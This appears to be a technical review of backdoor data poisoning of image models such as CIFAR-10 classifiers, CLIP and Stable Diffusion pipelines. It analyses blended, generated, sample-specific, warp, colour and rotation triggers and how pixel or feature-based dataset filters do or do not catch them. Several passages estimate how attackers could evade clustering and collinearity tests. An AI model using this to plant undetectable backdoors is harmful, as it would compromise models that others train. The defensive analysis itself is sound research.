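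With k = 2, the algorithm would therefore tend to split the pictures into light and dark groups, with poisons in both. Poisons are easier to separate when they make up a larger share q of the class, because the variance between poisoned and clean pictures is proportional to q(1 − q). This product rises from 0.09 when q is 10% to 0.22 when q is 33%. If the blended pictures come from other classes, the differences between classes can also help separate them.

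Looking for images far from the rest doesn't reliably find the poisons either. In the white-trigger example, a poison at α = 0.2 is about 3,210 grey levels from the clean class mean and a clean image is about 3,550 away, so a filter that removes distant images would mostly remove clean ones. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) tested such a filter on blends in CIFAR-10. Discarding the roughly 12% of images furthest from their class mean in pixel space reduced the attack success rate only from 86.5% to 84.2%.

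That outlier filter seems to be the closest published test of pixel distance on fixed-trigger blends. No published experiment appears to apply k-means, agglomerative clustering or DBSCAN to the raw pixels of these blends. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports, however, that blended poisons quickly form a compact cluster in a trained network's feature space.

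### Experiments on raw pixels

Two papers clustered raw images as a baseline for methods that use a trained network. Both used small patches instead of blends.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some MNIST handwritten digits and labelled each altered image as the next digit, with nines labelled as zeros. For each label, they reduced each raw image to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent patterns in the data, and then split the images into two clusters with k-means. They reduced the images first because distances are less useful for telling near points from far ones when there are many dimensions.

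In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) put a yellow and green sticker of 3 by 3 pixels on German 50 km/h speed limit signs and labelled them as 80 km/h. They assumed that the defender already knew which class was suspicious, and compared independent component analysis (ICA) with principal component analysis (PCA).

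The table compares the results with those of two trivial detectors, one that flags nothing and one that flags everything. The F1 scores for traffic signs are calculated from the detection rates that Schulth and colleagues report.

| Images and method | Within-class share | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing flagged | F1 | F1 if everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ICA | 10% | 58.6% | 90% | 15.8% | 18.2% |
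| MNIST, ICA | 33% | 90.8% | 67% | 86.4% | 49.6% |
| Traffic signs, PCA | 33% | 65.5% | 67% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Traffic signs, ICA | 33% | 63.1% | 67% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

When 10% of the images were poisoned, clustering did worse than the trivial detectors on digits by both measures. At 33%, it worked fairly well on digits but did no better than the trivial detectors on traffic signs. With principal components, it found 51.5% of the poisoned signs and wrongly flagged 27.6% of the clean ones.

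Results for individual digits varied widely around the average. At 10%, the F1 score was 48.6% for images labelled zero, but below 1% for those labelled one, five, six or seven. For seven, the accuracy and F1 together imply that the flagged group contained about 43% of the images and almost none of the poisons. The low score for ones is surprising because the poisons there were zeros, which look nothing like ones. The algorithm evidently divided the class some other way, perhaps by the slant of the handwriting.

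These experiments provide little evidence about detecting triggers. The sticker covers 27 of the 3,072 values in a traffic sign picture, less than 1%, so it has almost no influence on pixel distance. Whatever the clustering found was mostly the difference between one digit or speed limit and another, which appears within a class because the attacker changed the labels. A clean-label attack would not create that difference.

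A whole-image blend could be easier to detect than a patch because it affects every pixel, but the k-means calculation suggests that detection would still be hard at α = 0.2 and a poison share of 10%. That calculation relies on a hypothetical trigger and a simple model of photographs. It also applies less directly to independent component analysis, which normally rescales all the components to equal variance. Rescaling removes the advantage of brightness, but the method could still find other natural divisions in the data instead of the poison. A test on CIFAR-10 would be easy to run and more informative than either baseline.

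### Dense groups without an attacker

A search for dense groups also finds groups that no attacker planted, such as several sets of near-duplicates in CIFAR-10. Carlini showed five clean images that came close to triggering a different defence, one based on training behaviour. The four images most similar to each were all duplicates or near-duplicates. Deleting such a set does very little harm, since the copies add almost no information.

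Web data contains much larger groups. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) examined CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures of which they could still download 2.3 million. Some of the links now lead to a placeholder image with the text "this image is no longer available". Identical placeholders have a distance of zero, so they would join at any threshold. If they outnumber the images in an attacker's chain, removing only the largest cluster would delete the placeholders and leave the chain. The defender would have to examine every cluster above a certain size.

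A photo agency's watermark is mathematically a fixed trigger blended through a mask, but it should have little effect on clustering. If it covers a tenth of the picture at α = 0.3, it reduces the distance between two otherwise unrelated pictures that both carry it by less than 3%. It could still raise an alarm in a test that looks for a shared pattern in the mean or the variance. Repeated stock images are a bigger concern for clustering because they are close together at every pixel.

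In one case, a repeated image may have created a backdoor without an attacker. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP, a pair of networks that learn to match pictures with captions, on CC3M. They ranked the pictures by how isolated they were in the trained network's feature space. When they checked the top-ranked pictures by hand, they found similar pictures of birthday cakes with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. The dataset contained 798 of them, about 0.03% of the total.

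Huang and colleagues then searched for a trigger in their own model and in a public one trained on CC12M, a larger dataset. For each, they optimised a pattern to make the model respond as it does to the cakes. The two patterns had attack success rates of 92.38% and 98.92% when added to ImageNet test pictures. The researchers report that the recovered patterns showed the birthday cake, which supports their conclusion that the models had learned an unintentional backdoor. The high success rates alone would be weak evidence, because the patterns could have been adversarial noise.

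The 798 similar cake pictures appeared as outliers and not as a cluster because Huang and colleagues compare images in random batches of 1,024. The cakes are rare enough that only about three batches in ten contain any, so a cake picture usually has no similar picture in its batch. The pictures would form a group if the defender compared the whole dataset at once. It is unknown whether they would do so in pixel space, because that depends on how similar their layouts and backgrounds are, and licence restrictions prevented Huang and colleagues from showing the pictures.

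Flagging the cakes would be a false positive in the sense that no attacker was involved, but the pictures could still change how a model behaves. A defender who wants a safe model might therefore remove them anyway. Determining whether someone tampered with the data requires more evidence than the density of a group.

The shape of a group can also help distinguish blended images from near-duplicates. Near-duplicates tend to form a compact ball, in which the two most distant images are only a few times further apart than close neighbours. The evenly spaced chain is about 50 times as long as the distance between neighbours. A defender could set aside the compact groups and inspect only the long, thin ones, but this would miss a short chain between two similar pictures. It would also flag ordinary video, such as a slow camera pan in which each frame is close to the next but the first and last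 may have nothing in common.

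## Poisons made by image generators

Blending two pictures pixel by pixel produces images that look like double exposures, which a human reviewer could reject. In Carlini's example of medical scans, it takes a doctor to decide whether a scan shows disease, but anyone can reject a picture that is obviously not a scan. He therefore also built a chain of poisons with an image generator, which can produce more natural pictures between the two originals.

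### From a straight line to a curve

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The set of all possible codes is its latent space. Carlini used the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones.

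Moving gradually from one code to another tends to change what the picture shows. If one code produces a face turned left and another the same face turned right, the codes in between produce the face at intermediate angles. A pixel blend would show two ghostly faces instead. With G for the generator and z₁ and z₂ for the codes of the two end pictures, the chain consists of

image at α = G((1 − α)z₁ + αz₂)

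The codes lie on a straight line, but the pictures generally don't, because G is not a linear function.

A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a square of 10 by 10 pixels, 200 grey levels brighter than a plain background, moves from the left edge of a CIFAR-10-sized picture to the right edge. The left, middle and right positions don't overlap, so any two of these pictures differ by 200 at 600 values, a distance of about 4,900. The three pictures form an equilateral triangle, and the middle one lies about 4,240 from the line between the other two, far beyond the tolerance of 25 in the collinearity test sketched earlier.

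Carlini states that the test misses this chain but reports no measurement to support this, and shorter stretches of the chain may be straighter. When the square moves by a fraction of a pixel, the picture is an ordinary blend of the pictures at the two nearest whole-pixel positions. A chain of 500 such pictures would have 22 short straight pieces with about 23 pictures on each, and a search among close neighbours could find them. A real generator changes outlines, colours and background at the same time, so its path probably divides less neatly into straight pieces.

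The ends of the chain might also help the defender. A generator usually cannot reproduce a real picture exactly, so Carlini added a small interpolation between each real end picture and its nearest generated copy. He doesn't say whether he blended pixels there. If he did, the pictures in each of those interpolations lie on a straight line in pixel space.

The attack succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with 1% of the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images poisoned. Carlini attributes the slightly lower success rate to the less direct path, but one failure in ten trials is too little evidence of a drop, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. He gives no results for this attack with 0.1% of the images poisoned, a level at which the pixel blends often worked.

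### Whether neighbouring images stay close

Clustering can work on images that are close together even if they aren't aligned. Carlini introduces agglomerative clustering as a way to detect "arbitrary interpolations", but he gives no separate figures for the GAN-made chain. He also explains that pixel distance worked because the attack blended pixels, so the result may not apply to GAN-made images.

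The moving square suggests that the answer depends on the number of images. Moving it by one pixel changes the picture by about 1,550 grey levels, so the whole path is about 34,000 long, seven times the direct distance between its ends. These are the average steps between neighbours:

| Images in the chain | Pixel blend | Moving square |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (1% of CIFAR-10) | 10 | 68 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 100 | 695 |

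Single linkage would connect all 500 pictures at the threshold of 150 used earlier for a straight chain, but would leave the 50 pictures separate. At the rate Carlini tested, clustering therefore has a good chance of finding a generated chain if the steps are fairly even. Equal steps in latent space may not produce equal steps in pixel space, and one large jump would split the cluster.

A sparser chain would be harder to detect, but it might be a less effective attack, since the guessed label has to pass from each picture to the next. FixMatch trains on distorted copies, so the network may treat two pictures as nearly the same even when their pixels differ a great deal. Pixel distance alone therefore doesn't determine whether the label can pass between two pictures.

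### A different trigger for every image

Attackers can also use a network to produce triggers. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, argue that most defences worked only because every poisoned image carried the same trigger. They call an attack sample-specific if it gives every image a different trigger.

The attack usually called ISSBA borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network hides a short text string in each image as faint noise that depends on the image, so the poisons share a message but no fixed pattern. A classifier trained on them learns to associate traces of the message with the target class.

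To see what this does to the pixel tests, split the change to each image into the average change over all poisons, m, and an individual remainder, e:

poisoned image = image + m + e

The mean of the poisoned group moves by m. If the remainders e are unrelated to the images, the variance at each pixel rises by the variance of e, whereas blending a fixed trigger reduces the variance.

Li and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio for ImageNet pictures that corresponds to a typical change of about 11 grey levels per pixel value. Suppose that the individual changes average out to zero, and take the earlier hypothetical pixel with a standard deviation of 64. For a group of 500 poisons:

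| | Change in mean | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|
| White trigger blended at α = 0.2 | +27 | −36% |
| Individual changes of 11 levels | about 0 | +3% |
| Typical sampling error | 2 to 3 | 6% |

The mean shift disappears, and the change in variance is too small to notice at a single pixel. The variance-based defence of Aseervatham and colleagues would find no low-variance patch, and averaging its 20 suspect images would blur out the individual triggers. The largest principal component would not reveal a common direction either, because that signal depends on m.

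This argument requires m to be close to zero, and the definition of a sample-specific trigger does not guarantee that. Two triggers count as different even if they differ at only one pixel. A better indication is whether a trigger made for one image also works on another. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a trigger generator specifically to prevent this. They report how often the model still classifies a picture correctly when it carries another picture's trigger, which puts an upper limit on the attack's success:

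| Attack | Images | Success with own trigger | Success with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | at most 11.8% |
| Input-aware | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99.8% | at most 3.2% |
| ISSBA | ImageNet, 200 classes | 99.5% | 23.3% |
| ISSBA | Faces, 100 people | 100% | 98.1% |

On faces, the ISSBA triggers were almost interchangeable. Li and colleagues suggest this is because faces have similar features. They had also aligned the pictures. Averaging might therefore recover a common pattern, but the triggers could also be different patterns with the same effect on the classifier.

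Giving each image its own trigger does not protect the poisons if the unaltered originals are also in the dataset, because a search for near-duplicates with different labels could find the pairs. With changes of 11 levels, an ISSBA poison of 224 by 224 pixels would be about 4,300 grey levels from its original, compared with about 35,000 between two unrelated pictures in the running example. In the experiments, however, the poisons replaced their originals.

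### What the attacker has to control

ISSBA threatens anyone who trains on scraped data, because the attacker only has to alter training images and their labels. Li and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model or training procedure. The attacker doesn't need the victim's other images either, since an encoder trained on ImageNet produced triggers for faces that worked 99.5% of the time.

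The input-aware attack assumes a much more powerful attacker. Nguyen and Tran give the attacker total control over training, and the victim receives a finished model. They leave out defences that inspect training data because the victim never sees that data.

*LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) also starts from a model supplied by a third party. It replaces the hand-designed trigger with a learned one and reports 100% success on several benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The implementation documented in BackdoorBench's *attack.LIRA* trains the generator and classifier together, then fixes the generator and trains the classifier further. High success under these conditions is weak evidence that the same poisons would work on a classifier someone else trains from scratch.

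### Detection results for individual triggers

Li and colleagues tested six defences, all of which need a trained model. One, the spectral-signature method, looks for outliers in a network's features. When the researchers scored 50 clean and 50 poisoned images, the clean images received unexpectedly high scores.

The poisoning rate may explain this as well as the triggers do. As in the Tiny ImageNet experiments, poisons made up about 95% of the target class, so a method that looks for a minority could easily pick out the clean images instead. The attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned, but even then about four fifths of the target class would be poison.

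*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reports that its detector, which also examines a network's features, significantly outperformed earlier methods on ISSBA. The tests used 20 backdoored models, each with a different target class.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of attacks against nine recent defences and measured how often each attack still worked. On average, the fixed-trigger blend worked 27.2% of the time, the input-aware attack 26.5% and ISSBA 32.0%. Using a different trigger for each image therefore gave little or no advantage against these defences as a group, although results for single defences varied widely. The lack of a shared pattern seems to matter more for tests on raw pixels than for defences that work with a trained model.

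In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) put the same trigger in every training poison and use a family of different triggers only after the model is deployed. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the training trigger worked on 99.5% of test pictures, and the triggers not used in training worked on 97.1%. Three detectors, including Beatrix, performed close to chance.

All the detectors in that experiment used a trained model, but Lilith's training data also contains the kind of shared pattern that pixel tests are designed to find. The example triggers change pixel values by about 15 grey levels. If the training trigger is as strong and 500 poisons are added to a class of 5,000, the trigger would add about 13 times the average pixel variance along its own direction. By the power law used earlier, only about two dozen directions in photographs have more variance than that. A defender who examined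 the principal components might therefore see the trigger if it is not too smooth. This estimate is calculated from the reported trigger strength and needs to be confirmed by experiment.

### Poisoning only the labels

The main attack in Xu and colleagues' paper, Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB), leaves every training image unchanged. The attacker is a dishonest annotator who mislabels a few of the images. A generator helps identify a natural feature, such as a background colour, that some images in every class already have. The attacker gives the target label to images in which the feature is strong, and the model learns to associate the feature with that label. Later, the generator adds the feature to any image the attacker wants misclassified.

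A test for altered pixels will find none here, because the poisoned images are untouched photographs, like the clean ones. Any difference in their test scores reflects the chosen feature, not tampering. In the images-only setting, the data is not yet poisoned, because the attack happens during labelling.

The attack needs very few wrong labels. Xu and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the pictures outside the target class, so a rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 means 45 pictures. At that rate, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded 45.9% of the time with a similar number of wrong labels and 96.7% of the time at a rate of 1%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point. However, the generator must be given the true class of each picture it alters at test time, and Xu and colleagues did not test it with guessed classes.

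The mislabelled pictures still share a feature, so statistics for the target class could change slightly. If the 45 pictures lay two standard deviations from the class average in background brightness, they would raise the variance in brightness by about 3.5%. The sampling error of that variance is about 2% for a class of 5,000, and a defender rarely knows the clean variance.

Checking the labels is more promising, but automatic checks did badly. CleanLab, a tool that uses a model's predicted probabilities to find likely label errors, did not isolate the poisons. The model assigned their labels probabilities comparable to or higher than those it assigned to the labels of many correctly labelled pictures. Xu and colleagues limit this finding to the model, data and settings they tested. Five training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels also failed. Such methods are generally built for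 random errors, whereas the poisons' wrong labels follow a rule that a network can learn.

A person who looks at a lorry labelled "frog" can see that the label is wrong, whatever rule the attacker followed, but it is hard to find one of the 45 among 50,000. A reviewer would have to check about 3,300 randomly chosen labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ordinary datasets also contain honest mistakes, so a single wrong label is weak evidence of an attack. It would be more suspicious if errors from many classes all led to the same label, or if they all came from one annotator. Xu and colleagues recommend recording where data came from and having several parties label and audit it. A model trained on separate, trusted data would not have learned the attacker's rule, so it could also help by flagging labels that differ from its predictions for review.

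GCB held up far better than the other attacks against the nine defences, keeping an average success rate of 87.0%. One defence cut it to 23.9%, but six left it at 100%.

### A victim that generates images

In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) attack an image-generation pipeline instead of a classifier. A small network changes the generator's training input by at most about ten grey levels. The generated pictures then guide Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images by gradually removing noise.

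The spectral-signature method, tested on features from the discriminator, had a precision of 0.300, a recall of 0.105 and an F1 score of 0.156. The paper concludes that the poisons largely evade detection. The detector always flagged the 10% of samples with the highest scores, and by default about 30% of the samples were poisoned. Flagging 10% at random would give about the same precision (0.30) and recall (0.10), so the scores contained essentially no information about which samples were poisoned.

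The low recall alone is weaker evidence, because with a limit of 10%, even a perfect detector could find only a third of the poisons, for an F1 of 0.5. The setting also differs greatly from screening a dataset of photographs. Training started from one picture, the discriminator learned to treat poisoned inputs as real, and there were no classes within which to look for outliers.

The evidence for a backdoor is also weak. Adding a small square to the generator's input raised the output in that area by 0.0236 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about three grey levels. A clean generator that takes a picture as input might also reproduce a trace of the square, but Faisal and Jhuma report no comparison with a clean generator. They support their claim that the poison survives Stable Diffusion with example pictures.

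### Filtering out generated images

A defender could try to remove every generated image before training, using a filter that detects signs that a network made the image, regardless of the image's purpose. Such a filter doesn't depend on a shared trigger and could examine each image separately, like the frequency detector of Zeng and colleagues.

How much a filter for generated images helps depends on which images the attacker generates. Nearly all the pictures in Carlini's GAN-made chain are synthetic, so a good filter could remove most of it. An ISSBA poison is a real photograph with faint added noise, and a filter trained on wholly synthetic pictures might miss it. GCB's training images are real, so the filter could catch only the generated pictures that the attacker later uses on the finished model. Xu and colleagues found that those pictures closely matched clean ones on seven general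 measures of image quality and similarity, but a detector trained to recognise generated images might do better.

Harmless generated images are another problem. Suppose that a scraped collection of 50,000 images contains a generated chain of 500 and another 2,500 synthetic pictures that have nothing to do with an attack. A filter that catches 95% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 1% of real ones would behave as follows:

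| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generated poisons | 500 | 475 |
| Harmless generated images | 2,500 | 2,375 |
| Real photographs | 47,000 | 470 |

Only about 14% of the flagged images would be poisons, and even a perfect filter would raise that to 17%. Most of the false alarms are clean images that the filter correctly recognises as generated, so improving it would barely reduce them. Deleting everything flagged would remove about 6% of the clean data and leave 25 poisons. For a chain of poisons, that is probably acceptable, because the deletions would leave large gaps in the chain. If the dataset should contain only photographs or medical scans, the defender has good reason to delete the generated images anyway.

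## Poisons with shifted colours or changed geometry

An attacker can move a chain of blended images off the straight line between their parent images without an image generator, by brightening each image by a different amount or shifting it one pixel sideways.

Other attacks use no blending, and the change in colour or geometry is itself the trigger. For example, the model might learn that any picture tilted by 45 degrees belongs to the target class. Undoing the change makes sense when it was applied to blended images, because the blends are still there, but undoing the tilt in this example would only remove the evidence of poisoning.

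### Jitter on top of a chain

Carlini writes that colour jitter (small random colour changes) or small translations would stop agglomerative clustering from finding his poisons. He reports no experiment to test this, but the running example suggests when he would be right.

A CIFAR-10-sized picture whose values have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 64 is a vector with a Euclidean length of √3,072 × √(120² + 64²), or about 7,500. Making it 10% brighter therefore moves it about 750 grey levels. The table compares this with other distances for pictures of the same size. The one-pixel-shift value assumes neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, and the nearest-neighbour value uses the earlier model in which 16 directions hold 72% of the variance.

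| | Distance in grey levels |
|---|---|
| Next picture in an evenly spaced chain of 50 | 100 |
| The same picture, 10% brighter | 750 |
| The same picture, shifted by one pixel | 1,100 |
| Nearest of 50,000 clean pictures | 3,100 |
| An unrelated picture | 5,000 |

Brightening every picture by the same 10% does not help the attacker, because the chain stays straight and its steps grow only from 100 to 110. The attacker has to vary the change from picture to picture. Multiplying each picture's brightness by its own random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 puts neighbours in the chain about 500 apart on average, so single linkage with a threshold of 150 breaks the chain into fragments.

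A higher threshold would still work. The jittered pictures lie in a strip about 5,000 long and 1,500 wide, and by a rough estimate, a threshold of 550 would join nearly all of them. Most clean photographs should be further apart than that, but plain ones may not be. Two pictures of pale sky with equal brightness and a standard deviation of 10 are only about 780 apart. Carlini's claim therefore holds for a tight threshold but may fail for a looser one, depending on how close together the clean pictures are. A defender can measure those distances before choosing a threshold.

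### Allowing for brightness and contrast

The defender can also change the test. The repairs below follow from the blending formula, and no published experiment appears to test them.

Changing a picture's brightness or contrast usually means multiplying its values by a gain g and adding an offset o. A jittered picture in the chain is then

y = g · [(1 − α) · x₀ + α · x₁] + o

where x₀ and x₁ are the parents. Whatever the values of g, α and o, this is a weighted sum of three fixed lists: the two parents and a blank picture. All the poisons lie in the same three-dimensional subspace of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

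The collinearity test asked whether one picture lies on the line through two others. The new test asks whether it is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

v ≈ a · u + b · w + c

The defender finds the a, b and c that fit best and measures the remainder. This rank test checks whether the three pictures and a blank one span fewer than four dimensions. Collinearity is the special case where a + b = 1 and c = 0. For a jittered chain, the remainder is mostly rounding error and is typically 20 to 30 grey levels. For unrelated pictures in the running example, it is about 3,500. The chain contains as many suitable triples as before, so random sampling takes about as many trials.

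If the attacker changes the red, green and blue channels by different amounts, the defender can fit each channel separately. A change that mixes the channels, such as lower saturation, is harder to handle. Each channel of a poison is then a weighted sum of the parents' six channels and a constant, so the nine channels of three poisons span at most seven dimensions. But the three channels of an ordinary photograph are often nearly identical, so clean images can come close to passing this version of the test.

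Clipping causes trouble sooner, because a gain of 1.1 pushes any value above 232 past the maximum of 255. If the values are normally distributed, clipping affects about 4% of them and moves the picture by about 220 grey levels, far more than the rounding errors do. The defender can repair the fit by leaving out every position where any of the three pictures has the value 0 or 255, provided enough positions remain. After a strong change in brightness, too few may remain. Gamma correction, which changes brightness nonlinearly, also takes pictures out of the subspace.

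Clustering can be fixed in a similar way, by subtracting each picture's mean and rescaling it to a standard deviation of 64, which cancels the gain and the offset. The steps in the evenly spaced chain then range from about 75 to 150, so single linkage with a threshold of 200 would keep the whole chain in one cluster.

Both repairs accept more clean images. Several exposures of one scene now count as near-duplicates, and a video that fades to black while dissolving between two shots passes the rank test. Nearly blank images fit almost any pair, so the defender has to exclude them.

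### Shifts and warps

Translation takes pictures out of the three-dimensional subspace, but it preserves some of the straight lines, because shifting a blend gives the same result as blending its two shifted parents. If the attacker moves each picture by −1, 0 or 1 pixel horizontally and vertically, there are nine possible shifts, and pictures with the same shift are still collinear.

Shifts of up to one pixel split a chain of 50 pictures into nine lines of five or six each, leaving about 240 collinear triples instead of 19,600. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, random sampling would need about 86 billion trials per hit, or roughly half an hour at the speed assumed earlier. Shifts of up to four pixels allow 81 positions and leave only about three collinear triples, so the search takes more than a day. The smallest shifts therefore do little to help the attacker evade this test, although they disrupt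 clustering with a tight threshold.

The same reasoning applies to warps, which move different parts of a picture by different amounts. Applying the same warp to every picture in the chain leaves the chain straight, and it bends only if the warp varies from picture to picture.

The defender can undo varying shifts by trying every relative shift for each pair of pictures and keeping the smallest distance. If the attacker used shifts of up to four pixels, two pictures can differ by up to eight in each direction, which makes 17 × 17 = 289 comparisons per pair and about 360 billion for CIFAR-10. A GPU could do this many comparisons, and the neighbours in the chain would again be about 100 apart where they overlap.

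However, taking the smallest of 289 distances also brings genuine pictures closer together. Frames from a camera pan, photographs taken in a burst and repeated textures would all be more likely to merge. The problem gets worse as the distance ignores more kinds of change. A measure that allowed arbitrary smooth warps could match many pictures of one dark object on a plain background. It would then be easy to find a chain, but also many groups that involve no attacker.

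### Jitter and fixed triggers

Colour jitter matters less when the attacker blends one trigger into many pictures. In the earlier example of a white trigger at α = 0.2, ignoring clipping, random gains between 0.9 and 1.1 don't change how much the poisoned group's mean rises, and its variance still falls by 34%, compared with 36% without jitter.

Translation is more disruptive because it moves the trigger. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel inverts it, so if half the poisons are shifted, the pattern cancels out of the group's mean image. A search for unusual principal components could still find it, because a pattern and its inverse lie along the same line in pixel space and both contribute to the covariance. For most other patterns, shifting spreads the signal over several directions and weakens it in each.

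### A warp as the trigger

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight distortion of the image as the trigger. The attacker places a 4 by 4 grid of control points over the image, gives each point a random horizontal and vertical offset, and scales the offsets to an average size of half a pixel. Interpolating between the points gives a smooth field that sets where in the original to sample each pixel. The attacker uses the same field for every poison.

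Every poisoned image has the same warp, but the pixel changes differ because they depend on the edges in each image. Flat areas don't change. The changes mostly cancel out when averaged across images, so tests for a shared pattern detect as little as they do with other sample-specific triggers.

Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker controls training and hands over a finished model. During training, they warp 10% of the pictures with the chosen field and give them the target label. They warp another 20% with randomly altered fields and keep the correct labels, so that the network learns to respond to the chosen field specifically. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 99.55% of test pictures, and accuracy on clean pictures was 94.15%.

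After an explanation of the attack, forty people tried to pick out the warped traffic signs from a set of 25 clean and 25 warped images. They misjudged 28% of the images, compared with 5.7% for blended triggers. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%, so people could detect the warp some of the time, though it was hard to see.

The only test of a dataset detector used the spectral-signature method. The scores of 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images overlapped completely. Nguyen and Tran show the overlap in a pair of histograms but don't report a detection rate.

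Warped pictures may be easier to detect from raw pixels than this result suggests. Sampling halfway between two pixels averages them, which removes detail that alternates from pixel to pixel. A warped picture should therefore be slightly blurred in places, and these should be the same in every poison. When Nguyen and Tran trained without the randomly warped pictures, the network learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, so the warp does leave traces that a program can detect. It is unknown whether a detector could find them in a real collection, because resizing also blurs pictures.

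### Fewer shades of colour

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, make an even smaller change. They reduce each colour channel from 256 possible values to 32:

new value = round(31 · x / 255) · 255 / 31

For example, rounding changes a value of 100 to 99. Dithering spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to avoid visible bands of colour. Without dithering, no value moves by more than about four levels, and the whole picture moves by about 130 grey levels, little more than one step along a chain of fifty. In a test like the one for WaNet, people misjudged 49.4% of the pictures, about the rate expected from guessing.

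Yet a simple program could detect these poisons by listing the values that occur in each picture. The 32 permitted values are about an eighth of those possible, so a photograph is very unlikely to have all 3,072 of its values among them by chance. Dithering changes which permitted value a pixel receives but adds no new values. Wang and colleagues concede that a defence that checks colour depth could detect the attack. Saving the poisons as JPEG files would make the pattern harder to detect, but might also weaken the trigger. The check would also flag some clean pictures, such as old graphics stored with five bits per channel.

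The example shows why a small pixel change doesn't make a poison undetectable. The distance of 130 is measured from the clean original, which the defender normally doesn't have. Detection depends on how unusual the poison is among the clean pictures in the dataset, and a tiny change can make it extremely unusual. If the original is also in the dataset, the two stand out as near-duplicates, as with a faint blend.

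*BppAttack* also assumes that the attacker controls training. Wang and colleagues found that networks have difficulty learning such a faint trigger through ordinary training, so they add pictures with deliberately misleading perturbations and teach the network to ignore them. The trigger then worked on 99.91% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. They report that spectral signatures failed to separate 100 poisoned pictures from 900 clean ones, but they too show only a plot and give no detection rate.

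Their other experiments make it doubtful that the trigger alone explains how the attack evades detection. Neural Cleanse, a defence that looks for an unusually small pattern that makes a trained model predict one class, flagged the model when they trained it in the ordinary way but not when they used their own method. It also flagged Nguyen and Tran's model when they left out the randomly warped pictures. A victim who trains on poisoned data in the ordinary way might therefore have a better chance of detecting the backdoor than either paper's main results imply.

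### Shifted colours

*Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shifts all of an image's pixels in a colour space as the trigger. Jiang et al. search for the best shift with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. They use three measures of similarity to the original to keep the result natural-looking, and report that the attack withstands mainstream defences. *BppAttack* is a reason for caution about such similarity limits, since closeness to the original is a poor guide to detectability.

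Unlike a warp, a constant shift is the same for every poison. Suppose the attacker adds 10 levels of red to 10% of the target class. The class's average red value rises by one level, and the variance of the poisoned group doesn't change. If the average red value of a picture has a standard deviation of 32, as average brightness did in the earlier illustration, the standard error of the class average is 0.43 for 5,500 pictures. A defender who knew the true clean average would probably notice the rise, but an estimate from 30 clean pictures would again be far too imprecise. Comparing red with green might work better, because a photograph's colour balance should vary less than its brightness.

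*Kaleidoscope* (2023) also uses a colour filter, which it adapts to a particular model. It reports attack success above 84% in physical tests with different lighting and camera angles, and robustness to the spectral signatures defence.

### Rotation as the trigger

An attacker needs much less access to use rotation. *Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumes the attacker can add pictures but doesn't control training. The researchers rotated German stop signs and labelled them as 20 km/h speed limits. With four pictures rotated 45 degrees, or 0.01% of the data, the model misclassified 69% of rotated stop signs. When they used pictures from many classes and poisoned 1% of the data, the attack succeeded 81% of the time at 45 degrees and 58% at 15 degrees.

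Rotating a square image normally leaves black triangles in the corners, which would reveal the poisoning and could themselves act as a trigger. Wu and colleagues avoided them by rotating a larger image and then cropping it.

They tested activation clustering and spectral signatures, both of which work on a trained network's features.

| Pictures and angle | Detector | Poisons removed | Clean pictures removed |
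|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 45° | Spectral signatures | 76.8% | 17.8% |
| | Activation clustering | 79.8% | 39.9% |
| Traffic signs, 90° | Spectral signatures | 74.7% | 17.8% |
| | Activation clustering | 59.5% | 38.4% |
| Faces, 45° | Spectral signatures | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| | Activation clustering | 76.0% | 14.0% |
| Faces, 90° | Spectral signatures | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| | Activation clustering | 40.0% | 13.9% |

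Most of these results are far better than deleting pictures at random, so rotation leaves evidence in the features. However, the detectors also delete many clean pictures. The traffic sign data had a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or about 118 pictures. If the last column refers to the whole training set, only about 1% of the deleted signs were poisons. The roughly 25 poisons that the better detector missed are still a concern, because four were enough for a working attack on stop signs.

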